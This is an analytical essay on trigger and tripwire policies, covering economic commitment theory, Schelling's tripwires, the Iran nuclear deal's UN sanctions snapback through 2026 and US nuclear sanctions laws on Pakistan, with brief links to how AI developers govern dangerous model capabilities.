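# Trigger and Tripwire Policies: What Nuclear, Financial and Climate Rules Show for the Governance of Advanced AI

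## What a trigger policy is and why it may bind or fail

A trigger policy is a rule that fixes in advance what a government, company or treaty body will do if a specified event occurs or a measured quantity reaches a specified value. Bank regulators apply such rules when a bank's capital falls too low, stock exchanges halt trading after a steep drop in prices, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a trigger that could restore United Nations sanctions. Since 2023, several developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted similar rules for their own models, promising specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. A trigger meant to give warning or force action before serious harm occurs is often called a tripwire.

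Most triggers are more modest than these. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, define triggers as commitments that an agency negotiates beforehand, specifying what it will do in response to different monitoring results. They were writing about wildlife and public land in the United States, but the definition works well in other fields too.

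### The parts of a trigger

In an invented example, engineers watch the water level behind a dam above a town. The water level is the *indicator*. The *threshold* is the level at which the response is due, say 40 metres. The *response* is to open the spillway, which saves the town but floods some farmland.

Somebody also has to decide that the water has reached 40 metres. There is little to argue about when anyone can read the gauge, but a rule that requires the town council to first "find" that the level is dangerous lets the council avoid the response by never making the finding.

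The *default* is what happens if nobody decides anything. Suppose the dam's gates open at 40 metres unless the council votes to keep them shut. If the council is too divided or frightened to vote, the gates open. If opening them required a vote instead, the same inaction would lead to a flood. The Iran agreement used the first arrangement, known as snapback, under which the suspended penalty returned unless the Security Council decided to prevent it.

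Three further parts concern what happens after the threshold is crossed. A *waiver* is a legal power to suspend or soften the response, such as a governor's right to keep the gates shut for two days. The *way out* is the condition that ends the response. In this case, the gates close again when the water falls to 37 metres. *Revision* is the procedure for changing the rule, such as a review of the 40-metre figure every five years. Revision and waiver are easy to confuse. An authority that can raise the threshold on the day the water arrives holds a waiver, even if the statute calls it revision.

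Few real indicators are as clear as a water gauge. The study *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012) reports disputes over how cautious a trigger should be and which past state of nature to use as the baseline. The response may not be firm either. A separate review of such plans by Nie and Schultz found that agencies often used triggers to start protective measures they had promised with varying degrees of commitment.

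A trigger can be a date instead of an event. A scheduled review, or review clause, requires someone to re-examine a rule in a given year whatever the indicator shows. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, a law review article on the United States Congress, makes a related distinction between automatic adjustments, which change a policy by formula, and alarm bells, which only prompt Congress to act. His leading example of an alarm bell is an expiry date. Kamin prefers automatic adjustment where it is possible, because it works quickly and predictably, but he concedes that some information cannot be put into a formula. A carbon tax can rise automatically when emissions are high, but someone has to judge how it should change in response to new research on how sensitive global temperature is to those emissions.

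Responses also differ in size. The dam's operators could open one gate at 36 metres, a second at 38 and the rest at 40, or they could open everything at 40. Each small step causes little disruption, so the people in charge will take it more readily, and nobody gains much by disputing the last ten centimetres before a threshold. But the first steps may do too little against a danger that grows fast.

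### Why anyone would bind themselves

One reason for even a capable, well-meaning government to commit to a policy in advance is that legislatures often do nothing when the time comes to act. Kamin calls this inaction policy drift and gives the example of Social Security, the American public pension system. In 1983 Congress passed a rescue meant to keep it solvent for at least 75 years. The forecasts behind the deal proved too optimistic, and by 2016 the system's trustees expected insolvency in 2034, but Congress had not responded. A formula that adjusted taxes and benefits to the forecast would have needed no new vote.

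Drift is a failure to act, but Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that policy can fail even when policymakers act promptly, share one agreed goal and know exactly what their measures will do. In their simplest example, society would be best off if nobody built on a flood plain. Once houses stand there, though, the best available choice is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. Announcing beforehand that there will be no levees doesn't deter them, because they know a sensible government will protect the houses once they are built. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

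The two-period version shows where the error sits. Let S be social welfare, π₂ tomorrow's policy, x₁ what people do today and x₂ what they do tomorrow. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices depend on policy and, for X₂, also on what they did today. A policymaker who waits until tomorrow takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made today needs one more term on the left:

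(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

That term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behaviour, multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on welfare. In the flood plain example, it corresponds to the houses people build because they expect levees. Tomorrow's policymaker reasonably leaves it out, because by then the houses already exist.

Kydland and Prescott made the same point about inflation. In their model, unemployment equals u* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation), where u* is its natural rate and λ is a positive constant, so only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment below u*. A central bank free to choose each period will be tempted to create more inflation than people expect. People anticipate this, so inflation ends up too high while unemployment stays at u*. This can happen even if the bank weighs the whole future correctly, because it cannot make its successors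 take into account how their choices affect expectations today. The problem doesn't require selfish rulers or conflicting interests either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises in a society of identical households.

If nobody's behaviour today depends on tomorrow's policy, the extra term is zero and discretion does as well as a rule. The argument therefore does not support a trigger for earthquakes, although drift may still justify one. The argument is strong where banks, governments or companies choose their risks based partly on what they expect regulators to do later, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists the regulation of bank safety among its main examples. The rule need not be rigid. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can depend on whatever people will observe later, and a trigger is a rule of that kind.

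### The tripwire force

Policymakers who want a binding rule still have to find a way to make it bind. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, spent much of the Cold War on this problem. The United States had promised to fight for Western Europe, but Soviet leaders could well doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling proposes giving up the alternatives to fighting. An army that has burned the bridge behind it must fight, and its enemy has to plan for that.

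Schelling's main example was West Berlin. The 7,000 American soldiers there could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and after their deaths the American government could hardly have avoided responding. Some governments went further and tried to give up their own power to decide. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. In trigger-policy terms, the directive made resistance the default and allowed no waiver.

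Schelling also examined how commitments fail. If a commitment has a loophole, the opponent will expect the party that made it to use the loophole. The Western powers could not escape their commitment to hold their own sectors of Berlin, but their obligations toward the city as a whole were vague, and when the Wall went up they chose the lenient interpretation. Vague thresholds also invite what Schelling calls salami tactics. A child forbidden to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, without taking any single step that plainly breaks the rule.

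A third distinction, between threats that deter and threats that compel, matters more for economic and regulatory triggers than for garrisons. A threat meant to deter can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. When a threat is meant to make somebody stop or undo what they are already doing, the side making it usually has to start inflicting harm before anyone believes it. Schelling concludes that this side must be able to tolerate its own action for as long as the pressure takes to work. The threat also needs a deadline and a believable promise that compliance will end the harm, so that the target has a way out.

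In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) dispute that tripwire forces, which they define as forces too small to shift the local balance, deter at all. One of their objections is that soldiers' deaths do not necessarily lead to war. American losses in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993 led to withdrawal. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. They also cite Rachel Stein's work on revenge, which finds that public anger supports a war when leaders stir it up but seldom forces a reluctant leader into one. A president therefore keeps an unwritten power to waive the response.

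Their other objection is that an attacker who believes the response will come may still strike if he can win before it arrives and then hold the ground. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to back an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September North Korea put the number at 500 to 2,400. Stalin approved the attack in April 1950 and insisted on speed, so that the Americans would have no time to react. The Americans fought a major war in response, but the prospect of that response had not deterred the attack.

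The Korean comparison is the best evidence in the article, since the same men weighed the same attack twice within about a year. It is not a clean experiment, because Stalin also had reasons to do with China, and Reiter and Poast stop short of calling the troop cuts necessary and sufficient for the invasion. Their claim that a substantial British force in Belgium would have prevented the First World War rests on what German planners feared, as no such force existed. On Berlin, they report that the opened Eastern archives contain no discussion of invading the western sectors, even as a contingency. This undermines Schelling's main example of a successful tripwire, but it doesn't show that tripwires fail, because a garrison that nobody planned to attack was never tested.

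Survey evidence points the same way. Musgrave and Ward (2023), in *The Tripwire Effect*, asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on troops abroad and found, at best, a much weaker push toward war than many analysts assume. Survey answers are limited evidence of how a government would act in a crisis, and a dissertation by Slack argues that scholars underrate the political power of small forces and sets out conditions under which they deter a conventional attack. Even so, the burden of proof now lies with those who expect a small tripwire force to work by itself. Even a credible response is a poor deterrent if it arrives too late, and someone can usually decide not to respond after the triggering event.

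Commitments can also weaken with age. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convincingly promise never to use very powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. One method is for the country to tie its hands by making it more damaging to itself to break the promise later. This works only while the damage outweighs the gain from breaking the promise, and a large shift in power can increase the gain so much that an embarrassment that looks serious today would no longer deter it. Leaders may also change, or change their minds. Both problems apply to any trigger written years before anyone expects to need it.

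### Where to put the threshold

Two pieces of arithmetic help in judging a threshold. The numbers below are invented.

The cost rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. If a response costs $2 billion and would avoid a loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking at any probability above 2 percent. If it would avoid only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent. Suppose the trigger fires a hundred times at a probability of 3 percent, and the response always works fully. The responses cost $200 billion and avoid about $300 billion in losses, so the policy is a good one. But in about 97 of those cases no harm was coming, and each will look like an expensive mistake to the people who paid for it. Even a correctly set trigger can therefore lead to steady demand for waivers.

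The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a third option is often to wait for better evidence. How long anyone can safely wait depends on the lead time, which is the time between the trigger firing and the harm. The response must work within that time.

If the danger doubles every D months and the response takes R months, the danger will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/D) by the time the response takes effect. The threshold must therefore be no higher than the dangerous level divided by that factor. If harm begins at 800 units, the danger doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months, the factor is 2³, or 8, and the threshold should be at most 100 units. R must include every delay, including measurement, argument and lawsuits. If the figures are published only quarterly, it can take up to three more months to learn that the threshold has been crossed. Allowing for that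 delay raises R to 15 and the factor to about 13.5, which lowers the threshold to about 59 units.

If designers underestimate the speed of growth, the trigger fires too late. Designers who believed that the danger doubled every 8 months would have used a factor of about 2.8 and set the threshold near 283 units. If the true doubling time is 4 months, the danger passes 800 units six months after the trigger fires and reaches roughly 2,260 by the time the response takes effect.

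The two rules conflict. Lead time may require action at an eighth of the dangerous level, when the evidence is weak and the estimated probability is low. At a low probability, only an inexpensive response passes the cost rule. This is the best argument for grading the response, with inexpensive measures early and expensive ones as the evidence gets stronger. Grading fails if the only measure that works is expensive and slow.

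### Questions for each case

The first questions to ask about any trigger are whether the people running it can observe the indicator and whether the indicator changes before or after the danger arrives. Soldiers' deaths are easy to observe, but they occur only once an attack is under way. Indicators that give earlier warning are usually harder to read and easier to dispute.

The person with the formal power to waive the response is the most visible of those who could stop it. Others may include whoever certifies that the threshold has been met, whoever can rewrite the rule, and a leader who can persuade the public that the event did not really count.

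Schelling's point about tolerable pressure also raises the question of whether those who must impose the response can bear it. Sanctions cost the imposing country's exporters sales, and a regulator who closes a bank has to face its depositors. If the burden of the response falls on the people who can waive it, they have a strong reason to do so.

The last question is what people did in anticipation of the trigger. They may comply, as intended, but they may also stop just short of the line, hurry to finish before the response can arrive, as Stalin did, or take risks because they expect a rescue, such as building on a flood plain. Anticipation also makes the historical record hard to interpret. A trigger that never fired may have worked perfectly, or it may have guarded against something that nobody meant to do, as the archival evidence suggests was the case with the Berlin garrison.

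## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback of UN sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Governments have since tried twice to use the clause that could restore United Nations sanctions. The American attempt in 2020 failed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried in 2025, and most of the Security Council considers the sanctions restored, but Russia, China and Iran deny that the attempt had any effect.

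The UN Security Council's voting rules posed a problem for the deal's drafters. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Council had imposed its sanctions in stages after 2006, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The deal required ending those sanctions, but once they had ended, a Russian or Chinese veto could stop the Council from reimposing them, however badly Iran broke the agreement.

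### How the clause reverses the veto

The Security Council responded by unanimously adopting Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains its full text. The resolution would end the earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its opening steps, and paragraphs 11 and 12 provided a way to restore the sanctions.

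The procedure starts when a JCPOA participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the agreement. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member submits such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

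The voting rules are the same as before. Only the question has changed, and with it the effect of a veto.

| | Ordinary vote on new sanctions | Vote after a snapback notice |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the Council | Impose sanctions? | Continue sanctions relief? |
| Needed for a yes | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| If one permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
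| If the Council never votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The threshold for snapback is low, since it requires only a government's stated belief, whereas a nuclear test could set off the American sanctions laws on Pakistan and India. The resolution specifies no quantity of uranium, requires no finding by inspectors and gives no court a role. The Council promised only to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. Iran's friends therefore could not block the response by disputing the measurements. But the same wording did not oblige any participant to notify the Council, even if Iran broke the limits for years.

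After a notice, the state that complained could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that Iran had resolved the issue. The Council could also "decide otherwise", which would take a resolution that any permanent member could veto. After the 30 days, lifting the restored sanctions would take another such resolution, so the United States, France and Britain could each keep them in place indefinitely.

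Snapback would restore all six resolutions together, with no smaller penalty for a smaller breach. Paragraph 13 recorded Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal. A government that used the clause to enforce the agreement would therefore probably end it, which was a strong reason to wait.

The drafters also had to consider that companies might stay out of Iran for fear that sanctions would return. Paragraph 14 therefore said that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before sanctions returned. This protection was limited because it covered only contracts consistent with both the deal and the earlier sanctions resolutions.

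Under paragraph 8, the resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption day. The old sanctions could then no longer return, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, the resolution would not expire if the old sanctions had already come back.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. In 2020 his government proposed extending UN arms restrictions on Iran that were due to expire that October. The Security Council rejected the proposal on 14 August, and only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Later that month the United States gave notice under Resolution 2231 that Iran was not meeting its commitments.

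The American case rested on paragraph 10, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and which the Council had not amended after the withdrawal. Most Council members replied that the United States had left the agreement, so it was no longer a participant and could not invoke the clause. They continued to treat the sanctions as ended. The remaining participants later called the resolution "fully in force", according to a United Nations facilitator's report. The UN Secretary-General also continued to report on the resolution, issuing his fourteenth report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2022), in December 2022.

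The drafters had made the snapback clause immune to a veto, but it still depended on other states accepting that a valid notice had started the countdown to renewed sanctions. A sentence on the status of a participant that withdraws would have removed the ambiguity, but the resolution does not include one.

### What happened to the uranium

Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is under 1 percent in natural uranium and about 90 percent in a typical bomb. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to an enrichment level of 3.67 percent. In 2015 Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the UN Security Council that the deal would eliminate 98 percent of Iran's enriched uranium, taking Iran from enough for ten weapons to a fraction of what one weapon needs.

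Davenport (2025) writes in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran kept to its commitments at first and resumed prohibited activities after the American withdrawal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) date the breaches from 2019. By September 2025, Iran held 48 times the permitted quantity of enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the stock included about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which Iran could quickly have raised to weapons grade. The E3 counted this as ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount that could make one nuclear device. Iran again had enough material for about as many potential weapons as before the deal, and the material was much closer to weapons grade.

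### The European notice of 2025

The E3 had held back from triggering snapback for six years. They began the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020, spent months in talks to bring the United States back, and blame Iran for rejecting two compromise offers in 2022. Waiting had left room for diplomacy, but Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Snapback required 30 days' notice, so if nobody gave notice by about the middle of September, the sanctions relief would become permanent without a vote, to Iran's benefit.

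In July the E3 offered to extend the deadline once if Iran resumed direct talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. A meeting in Geneva on 25 August ended without agreement (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*), and the E3 gave notice on 28 August. South Korea, then the Security Council's president, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

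The Council voted on 19 September on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and abstentions from Guyana and South Korea. The draft fell five votes short, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. Reversing the question still decided the outcome, because if the same nine states had instead proposed new sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal even though it had exactly enough votes to pass.

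A week later Russia and China proposed moving the expiry to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* shows that their draft failed by the same count, with the same states on each side. The old resolutions came back into force at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

### Who was entitled to give notice?

Iran argues that the E3 had no standing to invoke the clause. Gholamhossein Darzi, its chargé d'affaires at the UN, said they had failed to meet their own obligations under the deal and the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had accused them of taking no effective steps to uphold their commitments after the United States left the deal. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in March 2026 that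 the Western powers had lost the right to use snapback through "chronic violations", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Iran's argument has some force as a complaint about fairness, because Iran had accepted limits in exchange for trade and the United States took away much of that trade while Iran was still complying. It is weaker as a reading of the resolution. The E3 never left the deal, so the objection that defeated the American notice in 2020 does not apply to them. Britain pointed out that paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The paragraph does not require that participant to have complied with the deal itself, and France denies having breached it. Iran has to rely on a principle from outside the text, that a party in breach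 of an agreement cannot claim its remedies. The resolution gives no court the power to decide whether that principle applies.

Another objection was that the parties should have exhausted the deal's dispute procedure first. But paragraph 10 only "encourages" them to use it, and the E3 point to their complaint of January 2020.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025. Russia, China and Iran hold that Resolution 2231 expired that day and that the old sanctions ended with it. The E3 and their supporters reply that only the paragraphs suspending sanctions expired, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. Paragraph 9 supports the E3's reading only if the notice was valid, so this dispute also depends on whether the E3 had standing to give it.

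### Legal effect without enforcement

On the majority's reading, every UN member must now observe an arms embargo on Iran, deny it missile technology and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. The Council normally relies on a committee of its members to supervise such measures and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The snapback clause restored the resolutions that created both bodies but did not change how the Council staffs and renews them.

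The committee has no fixed term, so it formally exists again, but Russia and China refuse to recognise it and it has no chair. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, took over the chair's functions and drafted the committee's quarterly report, but could not deliver it as the committee's own. The dispute also held up the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees. In March the Council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to discuss Iran, and it did so again in June by the same margin, United Nations records show. Russia and China could not veto these procedural votes, but the meetings did not get the committee working.

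The panel is more exposed to a veto because its mandate needs periodic renewal. In April, Russia and China rejected eight candidates for it. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an American draft, supported by 11 members, that would have extended the mandate for a year, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The drafters of 2015 had ensured that a veto could not block the return of sanctions, but they did not give the same protection to the panel that would check whether states applied them. They had little reason to expect this gap, because Russia's veto of the expert panel on North Korea, which ended 14 years of UN monitoring there, came only in 2024.

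National governments have to enforce the sanctions. The European Union committed to reimposing both the UN sanctions and its own nuclear-related sanctions without delay, according to *Iran* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. But Russia's ambassador said that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

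The restored measures were never likely to cut off most of Iran's income. Takeyh notes in *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* that they deal mainly with arms, missiles and nuclear technology, and that China was already buying about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports at a discount. The measures also allow states to inspect cargo going to and from Iran, but Takeyh thought it unclear who would do so. The extent of violations is uncertain because the panel that would have documented them does not exist.

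When the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback's success by whether the Western powers could recreate the panel. A year later they had not recreated it, so snapback had failed by his test.

### Iran and the inspectors

Inspections had broken down before the E3 gave notice. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began in June 2025 and withdrew its inspectors at the end of that month. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The prospect of snapback seems to have restored a little access. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power reactor in late August, and on 9 September Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures. Takeyh attributes this openness partly to fear of renewed attacks and partly to concern about the return of sanctions.

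Signs of that concern appeared in Iran as well. The Tehran Chamber of Commerce forecast that, in a pessimistic scenario, inflation could reach 90 percent if the sanctions returned. Sources told Iran International, a broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, that the chamber withdrew the forecast and that Revolutionary Guard intelligence officers questioned its members.

After the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. It formally ended the arrangement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, according to a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran did not carry out its threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the pact against the spread of nuclear weapons.

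A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible". Russia and China opposed the board's decision and could veto new measures, an obstacle the drafters of the 2015 deal had tried to avoid. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely.

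When the agency reported again on 13 November 2026, its inspectors had visited only Bushehr, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not confirm that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the 60-percent uranium is since June 2025, though this is not evidence that Iran has diverted it to a weapon.

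### Did snapback work, come too late or waste its leverage?

On the mechanism's second use, a notice, a draft resolution from the president and a failed vote brought the sanctions back on the appointed day, as the text prescribed, over the opposition of two permanent members. Those two members treat the restored sanctions as nonexistent, and the first attempt to use the mechanism had failed over a disputed definition. The mechanism worked as a procedure, and most Council members accept that the sanctions are back, but it hardly worked as a way to put pressure on Iran.

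The timing strongly supports the view that the E3 acted too late. Iran exceeded the deal's limits in 2019. By the time the E3 gave notice, Iran had accumulated its stock of 60-percent enriched uranium and its enrichment plants had been bombed, so the sanctions could no longer prevent the build-up. It is much less certain that notice in 2020 or 2021 would have prevented it. Before 2015, Iran had enriched enough uranium for ten weapons even though the same UN sanctions were in force and Russia and China accepted them. Early notice might also have ended inspections sooner and closed off the talks on an American return to the deal. The deal gave the E3 no smaller penalty to try in the meantime.

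Others argue that snapback was worth more as a threat. The sequence of events is consistent with this, since Iran offered some access while the threat was pending and withdrew the offer after the sanctions returned. But too much else happened for the sequence to prove much, including the June bombing, the board's November resolution and the war of 2026. The E3 also could not have kept the threat in reserve beyond 18 October without an extension.

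The strongest argument for critics of the decision is that Russia and China had proposed an extension. Their draft of 26 September would, on its face, have extended Resolution 2231 by six months. The E3 and their supporters objected that it asked too little of Iran. Denmark complained that it did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA, and France wanted Iran to disclose where the highly enriched uranium was. The extension might have preserved the Cairo agreement, or it might have given Iran six more months without inspections at the sites that mattered.

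Schelling's condition that a threat needs a believable way out helps explain why the bargaining failed. The E3 could promise to delay UN sanctions, but Iran also wanted assurances about American conduct, which only Washington could give. Araghchi said that France had made progress with Iran on a compromise but failed to get American approval. According to the BBC's *Sanctions reimposed on Iran 10 years after landmark nuclear deal*, Iran's president rejected an American demand that Iran hand over all its enriched uranium in return for a three-month exemption from sanctions, which he compared to "a noose around our neck each month". Araghchi recalled that the United States had left one agreement and then joined an attack on Iran during negotiations for another. In the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, he called talks with Washington "a pure dead end".

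The sanctions still give the Western powers leverage, since Iran needs a Security Council resolution to remove them. But Russia and China already act as though the sanctions do not exist, so Iran has less reason to make concessions to have them lifted.

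## Automatic US sanctions over the Pakistani and Indian bombs

The UN snapback needed other governments to enforce it. Decades earlier, the United States had written nuclear triggers into its own law that cut off what it supplied itself, mainly aid, credit and weapons. Congress began passing these laws after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Three of them, each named after a senator, shaped American policy toward Pakistan and India for the next quarter-century.

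### What each law required

The table draws mainly on the account that Grimmett gave in *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001), a legal report for Congress.

| Amendment | Triggering event | What stopped | What the president could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | A country without nuclear weapons acquires technology for enriching uranium outside international safeguards | Economic and military aid | Keep aid flowing by making certain certifications; from 1981, exempt Pakistan in the national interest |
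| Glenn (1977, rewritten in 1994) | Such a country receives or explodes a nuclear device | Aid, arms sales, government credit, American bank loans to its government and some exports; the US also had to oppose international loans | Delay once, for up to 30 days of congressional session; waive only if Congress passed a new law |
| Pressler (1985) | A year passes without a presidential certificate that Pakistan has no nuclear explosive device and that aid will reduce the risk of its getting one | Aid and military equipment for Pakistan | Sign the certificate; no waiver until 1998 |

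The laws applied at different stages of a weapons programme. One trigger was the purchase of enrichment technology, which can happen years before a country has a bomb but is easy to hide. Another was a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable but happens too late to stop the country from building a bomb.

Under the Pressler amendment, aid stopped unless the president signed a certificate. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, points out that half of the certificate concerned a fact and half a judgement. It adds that this wording replaced an earlier draft by Senators Cranston and Glenn and in practice favoured continued aid. The weakness was that the president had a stake in the finding, because withholding the certificate would damage his own foreign policy. AI developers have a similar stake when they judge whether their own models have become dangerous.

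### What officials knew about Pakistan

Well before the Pressler amendment existed, American officials argued over whether Pakistan had triggered sanctions. In January 1979, Saunders and Pickering warned in a State Department memo, *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, that Pakistan was moving "rapidly and secretly" toward a nuclear explosive capability, perhaps within two to four years. They thought this raised a serious question under the Symington amendment. At a White House policy meeting on 9 March, CIA director Stansfield Turner said the evidence clearly showed that the amendment had been triggered. According to the minutes by Rathjens (1979), *PRC Meeting March 9 1979*, the officials then debated whether the secretary of state had to make a formal determination, while two aid contracts awaited signature. A briefing paper released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes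 declassified records, listed two problems for such a meeting: how to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb and how to deal with the Symington amendment.

The Carter administration suspended aid in April 1979. But by the middle of the year, as the conference paper *Maintain Impediments* recounts, it had begun to settle on a much later red line, under which only a nuclear test would bring a tough response.

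In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to exempt Pakistan from the Symington amendment, as Pressler, the senator behind the 1985 law, recalls in his book *Neighbours in Arms*. A $3.2 billion aid programme ran until 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*.

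The intelligence did not improve, and in 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, about the country's nuclear programme. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that he either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to Dawn.

By August 1984, US officials saw a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship, and they expected a serious defeat either way. The phrase comes from records Burr published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015). The officials wanted Zia to promise not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, far below weapons grade. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged Reagan to threaten explicitly to end aid if Zia went further. He warned that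 vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began, in effect, to stockpile weapons. In his letter of 12 September, Reagan told Zia only that higher enrichment would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as other forbidden steps. Zia's reply did not mention the limit.

The Pressler amendment became law the following August. In the autumn of 1986, Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. According to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files, intelligence reports described dramatic recent progress toward one, and officials considered those reports reliable.

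The best-documented year is 1987, because of the records in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). In July American authorities arrested Pervez, a Pakistani citizen who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel for enrichment centrifuges. His arrest made another law relevant, the Solarz amendment of 1985, which cut off aid to governments whose agents illegally sought bomb materials in the United States. In August Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that American information indicated uranium enrichment above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off and said Washington "will have to accept my word".

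On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez, and the same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it on security grounds. James Leach, a member of Congress, had predicted the waiver the previous July, arguing that the law put the administration in such a difficult position that "a national security waiver is virtually inevitable".

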